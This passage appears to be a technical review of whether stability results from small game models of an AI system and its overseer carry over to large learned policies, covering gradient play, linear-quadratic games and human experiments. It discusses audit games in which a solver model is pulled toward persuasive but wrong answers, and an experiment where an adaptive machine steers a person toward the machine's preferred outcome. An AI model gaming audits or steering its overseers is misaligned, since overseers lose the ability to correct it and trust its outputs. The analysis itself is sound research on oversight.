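# Whether stability results from low-dimensional game models transfer to large learned AI policies

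## An AI and its overseer as players in a small game

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Some researchers in AI safety use it to describe an AI system and its overseer, the person or institution that monitors, corrects, rewards or retrains the system. Each reacts to the other. For example, a company sees its model do something unwanted and retrains it. The model then behaves differently, reviewers tighten or relax their checks, and the next round of training starts from there. The question of stability is whether this loop settles down, cycles or diverges.

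A game in which each side controls a single number can be solved completely with a few lines of algebra. A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and its overseers are people with habits, budgets and changing opinions, so it is not obvious that the algebra is relevant to them. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, needs formal control theory, and it draws on dynamic game theory for cases where several AI systems affect one another. Other papers from 2025 and 2026 model oversight as a small game. How far the results of such games apply to large models and their overseers is an open question.

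### Players, costs and policies

A game consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and a cost for each player that depends on everyone's choices. Some authors use rewards or utilities instead, which are costs with the sign reversed. If one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, the game is zero-sum. The interests of an AI system and its overseer are rarely exactly opposed, but they are not always the same either, so the usual model is a general-sum game, in which interests can partly agree and partly conflict.

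In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a typical example, the AI chooses at each step whether to play (act on its own) or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. A correction process under human control starts only if the AI asks and the human oversees; the human cannot override an AI that plays. The analysis holds the behaviour of the large pretrained agent fixed, so the players adjust only a thin layer on top of it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the problem to two probabilities, the chance that one model (the solver) gives an aligned answer and the chance that a second model (the auditor) checks it.

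An AI system can be called a player without assuming that it has wishes. Agarwal and colleagues call an agent "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour locally more probable. Likewise, "cost" can simply mean the quantity that the training procedure pushes down.

A policy is the rule a player uses to turn what it observes into an action. In small games the rule can be very simple, such as "choose the same number as the human". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the word for a specific combination of model weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and scaffolds (the software around the network). The simplest usage for a language model, and the one that matters for stability under training, is to call the trained network itself the policy.

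Two common ways of changing that network are fine-tuning and LoRA. Fine-tuning trains the network further on a narrower set of examples or rewards, which alters its weights. It is one of the main ways an overseer's corrections get into the policy. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices, whose product the model adds to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 pair has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

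### Equilibrium, and how players might get there

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player, the leader, chooses first and anticipates the other's best response. An overseer is the leader if it commits to an audit rule before anyone trains the model against that rule.

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) give both definitions for a person and an AI, with the person as leader. They also note that a Nash equilibrium is sure to exist if the costs are convex and the set of possible choices is convex, closed and bounded. A cost is convex if its graph is bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it.

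Neither definition explains how the players arrive. The simplest account is gradient play. Each player takes the other's choice as given, finds the slope of its own cost with respect to its own choice, and steps downhill:

new choice = old choice − step size × slope of own cost

Training a neural network works in much the same way, except that it adjusts weights rather than a choice. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) express six families of learning algorithms in this form, including multi-agent reinforcement learning. This shared form is the main reason to hope that small games and large learned systems have something in common.

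Gradient play stops at a critical point, where every player's own slope is zero. A Nash equilibrium inside the permitted range is always a critical point, but a critical point may not be a Nash equilibrium, because a player's slope is also zero where its choice is worse than every nearby one.

Whether play returns to a critical point after a small disturbance depends on the game Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each player's own slope with respect to all players' choices. Its entries are the rates at which the overseer's slope and the AI's slope change when either player moves. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches some direction. If it is a complex number, the matrix can rotate as well as stretch. A critical point is locally stable if all eigenvalues of the game Jacobian have a positive real part. Because gradient play subtracts the slope, deviations then shrink,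 at least when the steps are small enough.

### Two numbers, worked through

Let *h* be how much more closely than usual the overseer checks the AI system, and *m* how much more cautiously than usual the system acts. Either can be negative. Let the costs be

human: h²/2 + a·h·m  
AI: m²/2 − b·h·m

The squared terms penalize either side for straying from its usual level. The products couple the two sides with strengths set by *a* and *b*. The slopes are h + a·m for the human and m − b·h for the AI, so the game Jacobian is [[1, a], [−b, 1]] everywhere. Both slopes are zero at h = m = 0, business as usual, and each cost curves upward in its owner's choice, so this point is a Nash equilibrium for any *a* and *b*. The eigenvalues are 1 ± √(−ab).

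In the first case, a = b = 2. The human overseer's best response is h = −2m, so the overseer relaxes checks when the AI is more cautious. The AI's best response is m = 2h, so the AI becomes more cautious when checks tighten. The eigenvalues are 1 ± 2i. The real part is positive, so a disturbance dies out, and the imaginary part is nonzero, so play circles the equilibrium as it approaches. From h = 1, m = 0 and with a step size of 0.1, play moves to (0.9, 0.2) and then to (0.77, 0.36). Checks fall while caution rises, then caution falls too, and each step brings play about 8% closer to the equilibrium.

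One step of size γ multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √((1 − γ)² + 4γ²), so the distance shrinks only if γ is below 0.4. It shrinks fastest at a step size of 0.2, by about 11% per step. At 0.5 it grows by 12% per step, even though the eigenvalues class the game as stable. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) gives the general limit. For an eigenvalue with real part *r* and imaginary part *s*, the step size has to stay below 2r/(r² + s²). With a = b = 10 the limit is about 0.02, because players who react strongly to each other overshoot unless they adjust slowly.

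With a still at 2 and b set to −2, the overseer's cost is the same as before, but the AI's best response is now m = −2h, which means less caution when checks are tighter. The overseer likewise checks less when the AI is more cautious. The eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and the negative one belongs to the direction in which h and m move apart. From h = 0.1, m = −0.1, one step of size 0.1 leads to h = 0.11, m = −0.11, and after fifty steps they are near 12 and −12. Smaller steps only delay this. Play returns to the equilibrium only from starting points exactly on the line h = m, which a random start misses with probability one. Mazumdar and colleagues use a game with a Jacobian of this kind to show that a Nash equilibrium can be a saddle point, stable in one direction and unstable in another. They also prove more generally that gradient play reaches such a point only from a set of starting points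 with zero volume.

Each player's cost is convex in its own action, so the instability comes from the coupling between the players. Neither player is making a mistake by its own measure, because both costs fall as play moves away from the equilibrium, each equal to −1.5h². In the model they fall without limit, but a real overseer cannot do less than no checking, so a real pair would reach a bound that the quadratic costs leave out. The calculation therefore gives the direction in which play leaves the equilibrium, but not where it ends up.

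*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) gives the complete stability test for two players who each control one number. If the players minimize costs and stability means that the Jacobian's eigenvalues have positive real parts, a critical point is stable exactly when the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries and its determinant are both positive. Here the sum is always 2 and the determinant is 1 + ab, so the point is stable exactly when ab > −1. The paper also splits the coupling into a part that rotates play, which helps stability, and a symmetric part, which hurts it. The coupling is all rotation when a = b = 2 and entirely symmetric when a = 2 and b = −2.

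The order of moves also changes the outcome. If a = b = 2 again and an incident gives the overseer a standing reason to check more, the human's cost gains a term −h. This term is linear, so it shifts the critical point but leaves the Jacobian unchanged. The Nash equilibrium moves to h = 0.2, m = 0.4. An overseer who leads knows that the AI will answer with m = 2h, so it minimises 4.5h² − h and commits to h ≈ 0.11. It checks less than at the Nash equilibrium, and its cost is −0.056 instead of −0.02. With b = −2 and without the extra term, the leader's cost is −3.5h², which has no minimum, so no Stackelberg equilibrium exists unless something bounds the choices.

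### Rest without satisfaction, and motion without rest

Play can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. If the Jacobian is instead [[2, 2], [−2, −1]], both eigenvalues have real part 0.5, so play settles. But the −1 means that the second player's cost curves downward in its own choice, so play comes to rest with that player at the worst point available to it. Mazumdar and colleagues construct families of such games. Someone who watches a learned system and its overseer settle into a routine therefore cannot infer that the routine suits either of them.

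Players who each descend their own loss may never settle. Two of them can cycle forever, which a single learner descending a single loss cannot do. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook example of perpetual cycling, describes gradient play in a two-player game, and that the Lorenz system, a textbook example of chaos, describes gradient play in a three-player game.

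The two-probability game of Agarwal and colleagues is on the border between stability and instability. The solver's incentive to give aligned answers is zero when the chance of an audit equals Ω/R, where Ω is the pull of ordinary training toward persuasive but wrong answers and R is the gap between the reward for a passed answer and the penalty for a caught one. The auditor's incentive to check is zero when the share of aligned answers equals (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm). If Ω = 0.3, R = 1, a catch is worth 1, a false alarm costs 1 and an audit costs 0.2, then at equilibrium the auditor checks 30% of answers and the solver gives aligned answers 40% of the time. Doubling R halves the audits to 15% but leaves the solver at 40%, because the harsher penalty weakens the auditor's reason to check, and the drop in audits offsets the penalty's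 effect on the solver.

Each player's cost in this game is linear in its own probability, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero and the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, about ±1.4i with these numbers. Play circles the equilibrium indefinitely in the limit of infinitely small steps, but spirals outward with any finite step size. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly find that the equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor, and they add that tuning the models' weights may not be able to reach it at all. The algebra changes the two probabilities directly, whereas training can change them only by adjusting the weights.

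### What would have to be true of a language model

A result such as "the game with a = b = 2 settles" applies to a language model and the people who oversee it only if four assumptions also hold, or weaker ones that are still sufficient for the result.

Convexity is the assumption that each player's cost is bowl-shaped as a function of that player's own choice. This assumption let us conclude, without further checking, that a point where both slopes are zero is a Nash equilibrium. The existence theorem that Isa and colleagues cite also depends on it. However, a network's training cost is not a bowl-shaped function of its weights.

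The worked example also took the dynamics as known: both costs, both coupling numbers, the step sizes, and the fact that each side follows its slope. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a human in charge of training knows none of this. That person can't see the two probabilities or how the models will adapt to a given set of rewards, and sees only noisy samples of what the models do.

The test on the diagonal and the determinant works because the matrix has four entries. For a network with seven billion weights, the AI's own block of the Jacobian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Higher dimensions require more computation, and they also make some theorems false. Chasnov and colleagues (2020) prove that, when each player chooses a single number, a Nash equilibrium that is stable for one ratio of the players' learning rates is stable for every ratio. This result fails when the players choose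 vectors, which matters for oversight because institutions adjust far more slowly than training runs do. Whether fine-tuning uses all its dimensions is a separate question, on which the success of LoRA is one piece of evidence.

Finally, the overseer's cost was known, and *a* stayed at 2 throughout play. (The literature calls an overseer that doesn't change stationary.) In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the human and the AI each hold information the other lacks, and each has to infer the other's from what it can observe. Tomašev and colleagues let the human change. In their model, an assistant keeps a running average of its user's values, and its influence pulls the user back toward that average, so play itself changes the overseer's goals.

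"Transfer" from the small game to the large system can mean four different things, and an argument that is sufficient for one may give no support to another.

- A warning of failure carries over if something that goes wrong in the small game can also go wrong in the large one. This asks the least. The case b = −2 refutes the idea that convex individual costs are enough for stability, and refutes it for games of every size, since a large game can contain the small one as a part. It does not show that any actual model and its overseers are in that position.
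- A sufficient condition carries over if a test that guarantees settling in the small game, such as ab > −1, has a counterpart that guarantees it in the large one. For this, every assumption that the proof uses has to hold, or somebody has to find a proof that manages without it.
- A design remedy carries over if a fix that somebody derived from the small game works in the large one, whether or not the proof comes along. Mescheder and colleagues turned their eigenvalue analysis into an extra training term and used it to stabilise networks that are notoriously hard to train. Agarwal and colleagues drew from their unstable equilibrium the lesson that rewards should keep changing, and tried this on a coding model with seven billion parameters, using LoRA. The share of wrong solutions fell from 62% to 29%, while with fixed rewards it stayed near 60%. Each variant had a single training run, and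 on a second benchmark the model also declined to answer much more often.
- A numerical prediction carries over if a figure such as the step limit of 0.4 is right for the large system too. That figure depends on every coefficient in both costs. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, did find people landing close to calculated values, in games where each side controlled one number and the experimenters had written both costs themselves.

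## Linear-quadratic games: what is proved and what already fails

In the two-number game of checks and caution, only the players' choices carry over from one round to the next. In real oversight, errors carry over too, and one that nobody corrects this month may have grown by next month. The simplest game with this kind of carryover is the linear-quadratic game, a standard model in control theory. Since 2018, researchers have used it to find out when policy gradient settles. Policy gradient is gradient play in which each player adjusts the parameters of its policy rather than a single action. Many methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, are versions of it.

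### The state, the costs and the policies

A vector *z*, the state, describes the situation that all players share. For two players it changes from one step to the next as follows:

z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B₁·u₁(t) + B₂·u₂(t)

The matrix A determines what the state does if nobody acts, *u₁* and *u₂* are the players' actions, and B₁ and B₂ determine what those actions do to the state. In a model of oversight, *z* might contain the gap between a system's error rate and the tolerated rate, and the length of the backlog of cases for review. At each step player *i* pays

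zᵀQᵢz + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ

and its total cost is the expected sum over all future steps. Qᵢ sets how much the player minds each kind of deviation, and Rᵢ sets how expensive its own actions are.

The players use linear policies, uᵢ = −Kᵢ·z, so learning means adjusting the entries of the matrix Kᵢ. Once these are fixed, the state evolves according to the matrix Ā = A − B₁K₁ − B₂K₂, and the costs are finite only if Ā shrinks the state over time. The state is stable if it returns to zero under fixed policies. Learning is stable if the policies settle, which may not happen even when the state is stable.

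At a Nash equilibrium, two equations hold for each player:

Pᵢ = Qᵢ + KᵢᵀRᵢKᵢ + ĀᵀPᵢĀ  
RᵢKᵢ = BᵢᵀPᵢĀ

Player *i*'s future cost from any state z is zᵀPᵢz. The second equation is the condition that no small change in Kᵢ lowers that cost. With one player, the two equations reduce to the Riccati equation, which engineers solve routinely. With two players, the Riccati equations are coupled because Ā contains both K₁ and K₂, so neither player can work out its own policy without the other's. Solving them also requires knowing A, B, Q and R. Policy gradient can work without them because a player can estimate the slope of its cost from experience, so it is closer to how people train neural networks.

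### One player, and two players with opposed interests

Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that policy gradient finds the best policy when there is only one player, even though the problem is not convex in general. For states with three or more components, they constructed a problem in which two policies have finite cost but the policy halfway between them has infinite cost, because it lets the state grow without bound.

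A property called gradient domination takes the place of convexity:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ·‖∇C(K)‖²

The left side is the excess cost of policy K over the best policy K*, and the right side is a constant times the squared size of the slope. If the slope is zero, the excess cost is also zero, so learning cannot stall at a suboptimal policy. The result requires random starting states that cover every direction of the state space. Otherwise, a slope of zero might only mean that training never included the situations the policy handles badly.

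Proving convergence takes more than gradient domination, because the standard theorems assume a smoother cost than this one, which goes to infinity as a policy approaches the point of losing control of the state. Fazel and colleagues showed that the cost is smooth enough away from this boundary. Their convergence guarantee holds from any initial policy that keeps the state under control, even if the learner estimates gradients from simulated runs.

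*Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves a similar result for two players with exactly opposed interests. The problem is nonconvex for both players, but under mild conditions every point where both players' gradients are zero is still the Nash equilibrium. The method updates the players in turn, unlike simultaneous gradient play. One player trains to convergence against a fixed opponent, the opponent takes a single step, and the cycle repeats. If that step would take the opponent's policy outside a region where the system is guaranteed to stay stable, a projection brings it back. A 2019 follow-up, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, also updates the players in sequence and assumes a routine that returns the first player's best reply to any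 fixed opponent.

The order of updates matters for oversight. A company that finishes retraining its model before each change to its audit rules is close to the nested scheme, while one that changes the rules during training is closer to simultaneous play.

### How the guarantee fails in general-sum games

Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, dropped the assumption that players have opposed interests and let all players learn at once. They found that policy gradient can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium even if the players start very close to it.

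Their proof first holds every player fixed except player *i*. Player *i* then faces the one-player problem of Fazel and colleagues, which is not convex, so the game is not convex either. This leaves open whether play can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

The same reduction rules this out for linear-quadratic games. If player *i*'s slope is zero, the one-player theorem implies that its policy is the best reply to the others. When all the slopes are zero, this is true of every player, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. Policy gradient therefore cannot converge to any other kind of point. If the coupled Riccati equations have a single solution, it either converges to that equilibrium or does not converge.

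A 2018 theorem shows that gradient play almost surely misses an equilibrium that is a saddle, and the remaining steps extend it to these games. The theorem assumes smooth costs, but here the costs are infinite for policies that lose control of the state. Mazumdar and colleagues show that the slopes still vary smoothly among the policies that keep control, so the Jacobian describes play near the equilibrium. If the step sizes are small enough, one round of learning is a smooth map that can be run backwards. The stable manifold theorem then implies that the starting points from which this map leads into the saddle lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and therefore with no volume. Running the map backwards from this surface cannot give it any volume, so the 2018 theorem carries over.

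A zero-sum game cannot have an equilibrium of this kind. One player's gain from a joint change is the other's loss, so the two coupling blocks of the Jacobian are opposites and only rotate play, as in the two-number game with a = b = 2. The only other terms are each player's own curvature, which does not push play away from a Nash equilibrium. In a general-sum game, the coupling blocks need not cancel, and they outweigh the curvature if they are strong enough.

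### A search through random games

The theorem applies only to games that have a saddle equilibrium. To find such games, Mazumdar and colleagues randomly searched roughly the smallest nontrivial games. The state had two components and each of the two players had a one-dimensional action, so each player learned two parameters, four in all. For each setting of the other constants, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries between 0 and 1, computed a Nash equilibrium from the Riccati equations, and checked the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian at that equilibrium.

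Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient almost surely avoids. Mazumdar and colleagues reported the same worst case, about 25%, from a similar search in 2018.

These percentages describe one family of games, designed so that the players have different priorities. Player 1 puts a weight of 0.01 on the first component of the state and 1 on the second. Player 2 puts a weight of 1 on the first and a smaller weight *q* on the second. The search results are also not fully consistent about where failures occur. A constant *b* sets how strongly player 2 moves the first component. When *b* is zero, the paper reports a failure rate of at least 5% for every tested combination of *q* and player 2's action cost. But it also reports no failures along a range of *b* that includes zero. This inconsistency doesn't affect whether unstable games exist,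 because the paper prints two of them in full.

In one of the two, *b* is 0, *q* is 0.147, both players' action costs are 0.01, and

A = [[0.588, 0.028], [0.570, 0.056]]

The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian at the equilibrium are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. The learning is unstable, even though the state would shrink to zero if neither player ever acted.

Mazumdar and colleagues started both players within 0.25 of the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. At that step size, each round of learning shrinks a small deviation by about 54% in the most stable direction and grows it by about 1% in the least stable one, where it takes about 66 rounds to double. The players moved away from the equilibrium and ended in a limit cycle, a closed loop that they kept repeating, although someone who watched only the early rounds could easily conclude that they were converging. Different starting points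 led to the same loop. Averaging the policies over time did not recover the equilibrium, although it does in some simpler games that cycle. As in the two-number game with b = −2, smaller steps would not make the players converge.

### Avoiding one equilibrium and finding another

Learning that avoids one equilibrium may converge to another instead of cycling endlessly, because a linear-quadratic game can have several equilibria. *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon, 2026) studies games whose state is a single number. Even these can have up to 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria for N players, or three for two players and 127 for seven.

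Their formula for the cost makes it possible to check a case with only two parameters. Suppose an error grows by a factor of 2.5 per step if nobody acts, and the players' corrections reduce that factor to 2.5 − K₁ − K₂. Starting from an error of 1, and with a weight of 0.5 on the error, player *i* pays

(0.5 + Kᵢ²) / (1 − (2.5 − K₁ − K₂)²)

In one equilibrium the players share the work equally, with K₁ = K₂ = 1 and a cost of 2 each. The eigenvalues there are 16.9 and −0.89, and the negative one corresponds to the direction in which one player does more and the other less. Players who start slightly out of balance move away from equal shares and end at one of two other equilibria, both stable. In each of these, one player has K ≈ 1.83 and a cost of 4.57, while the other has K ≈ 0.27 and a cost of 0.68. If the players were an overseer and an AI system, they would settle, but one would do nearly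 all the correcting, and a small difference at the start would determine which one.

This limits what the random search can show. For the two printed games, the simulations confirm that play cycles. For the other games counted as failures, the eigenvalues show only that the equilibrium the solver happened to find is a saddle. Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium in N-player General-sum Linear-quadratic Games*, point out that nobody knows whether those games have a unique equilibrium.

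The state can also diverge when the players are already at an equilibrium, so the failure has nothing to do with learning. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, so a cost one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. Total cost then stays finite even if the state grows, as long as it grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step. With γ = 0.5, that allows growth of up to 41% per step. In a seven-player game with low discount factors, Cavalagli and colleagues computed equilibria at which the state diverges even though no player has a reason to change its policy.

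### What later work adds

The most general positive result, by Hambly and colleagues, covers any number of players with any mix of shared and opposed interests who all update at once, and guarantees that their costs approach the equilibrium costs at an exponential rate. The guarantee holds when the game has a fixed last step, each player learns a separate policy for every step, and the randomness in the system satisfies an inequality. The main theorem is about natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient so that directions in which the state rarely moves count as much as the others. A second theorem extends the guarantee to ordinary policy gradient under stricter conditions.

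*Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) explains that, under standard assumptions, a game with a fixed last step has only one equilibrium, which can be found by solving the Riccati equations backwards from that step. As the last step moves further away, this calculation may approach one of the equilibria of the endless game, fall into a repeating cycle, or do neither. The result can depend on the costs that the players attach to the final state. The authors tried a million combinations of final costs in a game whose endless version has three equilibria, and the calculation went to either the first or the third.

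Hambly and colleagues attribute much of their result to noise, which they say can help players escape the traps found in 2019. Their equations suggest a different explanation, at least for natural policy gradient with known parameters. The update depends only on A, B, Q, R and the current policies, so runs that differ only in noise follow the same path. Increasing all the randomness, at the start and along the way, by the same factor also leaves their inequality unchanged. The inequality limits how unevenly the randomness is spread, and which games and initial policies the theorem covers.

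The fixed last step is a better candidate. The update for the last step depends on no later policy, so its policy can settle first. Once it has, the step before it can settle too, and so on back to the first step. The long game becomes a sequence of one-step games, and learning is stable near the equilibrium if it is stable in each of them.

A link can still be unstable, depending on the players' objectives. In one single-step example, player 1's action moves the two components of the state by 1 and 0.5, and player 2's action moves them by 0.5 and 1. Player 1 puts weights of 0.01 and 1 on the components, player 2 puts weights of 1 and 0.01, and both have a penalty of 0.01 on their actions. Each player therefore cares most about the component that the other moves most. Up to a constant factor, the Jacobian for natural policy gradient is [[0.27, 0.505], [0.505, 0.27]], with eigenvalues 0.775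 and −0.235, so the players move away from their only equilibrium. At every noise level, this instability remains and the game fails the inequality. If both players put a weight of 1 on each component, with everything else the same, the eigenvalues are 2.26 and 0.26 and learning settles.

Having few parameters therefore does not guarantee stability. A game with only four parameters may never settle, while the one-player and zero-sum theorems hold for policies with any number of parameters. Those theorems depend on how the players' interests are related, and they do not cover an overseer and an AI system with partly shared goals.

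Other positive results also restrict how the players' interests and actions combine:

- *Reinforcement Learning in Nonzero-sum Linear Quadratic Deep Structured Games*, a 2020 paper on identical players, covers players who affect one another only through an aggregate of what all of them do. This reduces the proof to the one-player case.
- *Policy Optimization for Continuous-time Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean Field Games* (2025) proves convergence for a continuum of players, each of whom responds to a weighted average of the others.
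- *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses simultaneous policy gradient in games that are close to potential games. In a potential game, a single function tracks how each player's cost changes when that player changes its policy, so all the players are in effect descending the same slope.

No general theorem covers the games that fall between these cases. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) states that the convergence of policy gradient in general-sum games is not fully understood, and that natural policy gradient may also fail in games without noise if the initial policies and step sizes are badly chosen. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (September 2026) still lists both the 2019 counterexamples and the finite-horizon theorem.

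### Whether harder problems fail as often

Mazumdar and colleagues infer from their search that with more complicated costs, policies and dynamics, Nash equilibria "may often be avoided". The evidence supports a weaker claim than that harder problems fail at least as often as the small ones.

Failure remains possible in larger games, but the failure rate found in the search is too sensitive to the constants to be extrapolated to games of a different size, let alone to neural networks. The rate ranged from 0 to 25% as the constants varied, even though the size of the game never changed.

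The later work doesn't show a steady trend with size either. The inequality of Hambly and colleagues becomes harder to satisfy with more players, larger states and longer games. Their two example games that satisfy it end at steps two and one and have actions that have very little effect. But the inequality is only a sufficient condition, and they also observed convergence in a game that violates it. In large populations where each player's influence shrinks as 1/N, the requirement becomes easier to meet as N grows. That helps with markets and crowds, but not with one overseer and one AI system that both have a large influence on the state.

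Salizzoni and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of size. They generated 100,000 random games for each combination of state size and number of players, and recorded how often the backward Riccati calculation converged, cycled or did neither. Analysts can use this calculation to compute an equilibrium, but it can converge even in a game whose players would never reach that equilibrium by learning. To count how many equilibria learning avoids at different game sizes, researchers would need to repeat the 2019 eigenvalue check on larger games.

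The proof gives a better reason than the percentages to expect trouble in harder problems. Every critical point of a linear-quadratic game is a Nash equilibrium because each player, with the others fixed, faces a problem in which a zero gradient guarantees the best policy. A player whose policy is a neural network has no such guarantee in general. Its training can miss an equilibrium in the ways described here, and it can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium.

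## Experiments with people in one- and two-dimensional games

The convergence theorems for linear-quadratic games assume that every player follows the slope of its own cost. A group at the University of Washington has run the most direct tests of whether people do this. In its experiments, people play small games against an adaptive algorithm, and the group compares the outcomes with equilibria it calculated beforehand.

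### One number each

Chasnov and colleagues collected the data for their 2023 preprint online in 2020. (A journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.) They ran three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor left or right, and its position was their action *h*, between −1 and 1. A bar on the screen showed their current cost, and the instructions told them to keep it as small as possible. The screen did not show the machine's action *m*. The costs were

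human: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125  
machine: m²/2 + h² − hm

The game Jacobian is [[1, −1/3], [−1, 1]], with eigenvalues of about 1.58 and 0.42, so gradient play would settle at the Nash equilibrium. The experimenters chose the coefficients so that different theories of play predict different resting points:

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
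| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Mutually consistent expectations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### The speed of the machine

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent on its own cost, at one of seven rates. At a rate of zero it stayed at −0.2, its part of the Nash equilibrium. At the highest rate it matched the cursor at once (m = h). People's typical actions moved from the Nash equilibrium at the lowest rate to the Stackelberg equilibrium at the highest. At each of these two rates, the average action was statistically indistinguishable from the predicted equilibrium and clearly different from the other.

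The result at a rate of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The experimenters had fixed the machine's action at its equilibrium value, so the result shows only that people find the best reply to a constant action.

The shift is more informative, because gradient play by both sides cannot produce it. Changing the players' speeds changes how they approach a critical point, but not where it is. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that the participants were not using gradient descent on their own action. A participant who moves the cursor and watches the bar sees the combined effect of the move and the machine's reply.

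A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let ρ be the fraction of the machine's reply that is complete when the person judges a small move. Play then comes to rest at

h = (22ρ − 10) / (50 + 10ρ)

This gives −0.2 if the machine has not yet replied, 0.2 if it has replied fully, and about 0.02 if it is halfway. The preprint's simulations use a similar model, in which a simulated person tries a small change, lets the machine take K steps and then compares costs. There, ρ = 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ, where α is the machine's rate. The outcome depends on the machine's speed relative to how long the person waits, so a numerical prediction about an overseer would need both. An overseer who changes an audit rule and waits for the retrained model before judging the change is close to the Stackelberg case, even if nobody intended the overseer to lead.

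### A machine that models the person, and one that steers

In the other two experiments, the machine chose a policy, m = L·h plus a constant, and changed it between trials.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to it. It ran pairs of trials that differed only in the constant, and divided the change in the person's action by the change in its own. It then switched to the policy that would be best if the person kept reacting at that rate. People adjusted to the new policy and the machine estimated again, for ten rounds. In theory, L rises from 1 to about 1.35, and the remaining error roughly halves each round near the end. At that value, each side's expectation about the other is correct, and each side's policy is the best one given that expectation.

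By the end, the slopes of both sides' policies were statistically indistinguishable from these values. The actions had moved away from the Stackelberg equilibrium but still differed from the predicted actions. The machine also did worse as its model of the person improved. Its predicted cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls. The machine treated the person's way of reacting as fixed, although the machine's own policy was changing how the person reacted.

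In the third experiment, the machine took this influence into account. It ran pairs of trials with slightly different values of L, compared its costs, and moved L in the direction that lowered them. Over ten rounds, people's actions moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium toward the machine's optimum at zero.

At that point, moving the cursor slightly to the right raises the person's cost at a rate of 2/15, but raising *m* lowers it at a rate of 22/75. If the machine changes *m* by L = 5/11 times any change in the cursor's position, the two effects cancel and the person has no reason to move. The machine can make almost any point the person's best choice in this way, as long as its action affects the person's cost there. It does not need to know the person's cost function or deceive anyone.

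The predicted cost to the person is 0.096, which is 20% above the Stackelberg value where the experiment began but well below the Nash value of 0.144. In this game, people were therefore better off being steered than playing a machine that did not respond to them, though that ordering depends on the game's coefficients.

The statistical evidence for the endpoint is weaker than for the first experiment. The final actions did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but the P values (0.07 for the person and 0.06 for the machine) were close to the 0.05 cutoff, and the final policy slopes did differ from the predicted ones. The test statistics also fit a sample of about ten people better than the stated 20, since a t statistic of 2.1 gives P ≈ 0.07 with ten people and P ≈ 0.05 with 20. A smaller sample would make a real difference from the prediction harder to detect.

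Two variants make the steering result more convincing. In one, the machine started with a policy that ignored the cursor (L = 0), and play still moved to the machine's optimum. In the other, the experimenters placed the machine's optimum at each of nine points on a grid, and play moved toward the chosen point.

Chasnov and colleagues note that a person could respond by reasoning about the machine's policy, the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on without end. They saw no sign of this and suggest limited computing resources on both sides as a reason. The experiment's design may also have contributed, because participants saw only their own cost, in 20-second trials, and had little chance to work out that their behaviour was training the machine. An institution that could study logs for months would have a better chance. The warning still applies to AI oversight in a limited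 form, since an overseer who makes the best choice at every step can end up with the outcome the other player wants. Researchers have looked for similar shaping between language models.

### Costs that are not quadratic

Chasnov and colleagues repeated all three experiments with another 60 people and costs that were not quadratic. The person's cost was

1 − 2·(1 − h)^0.175 · (h + 1.1m)^0.5

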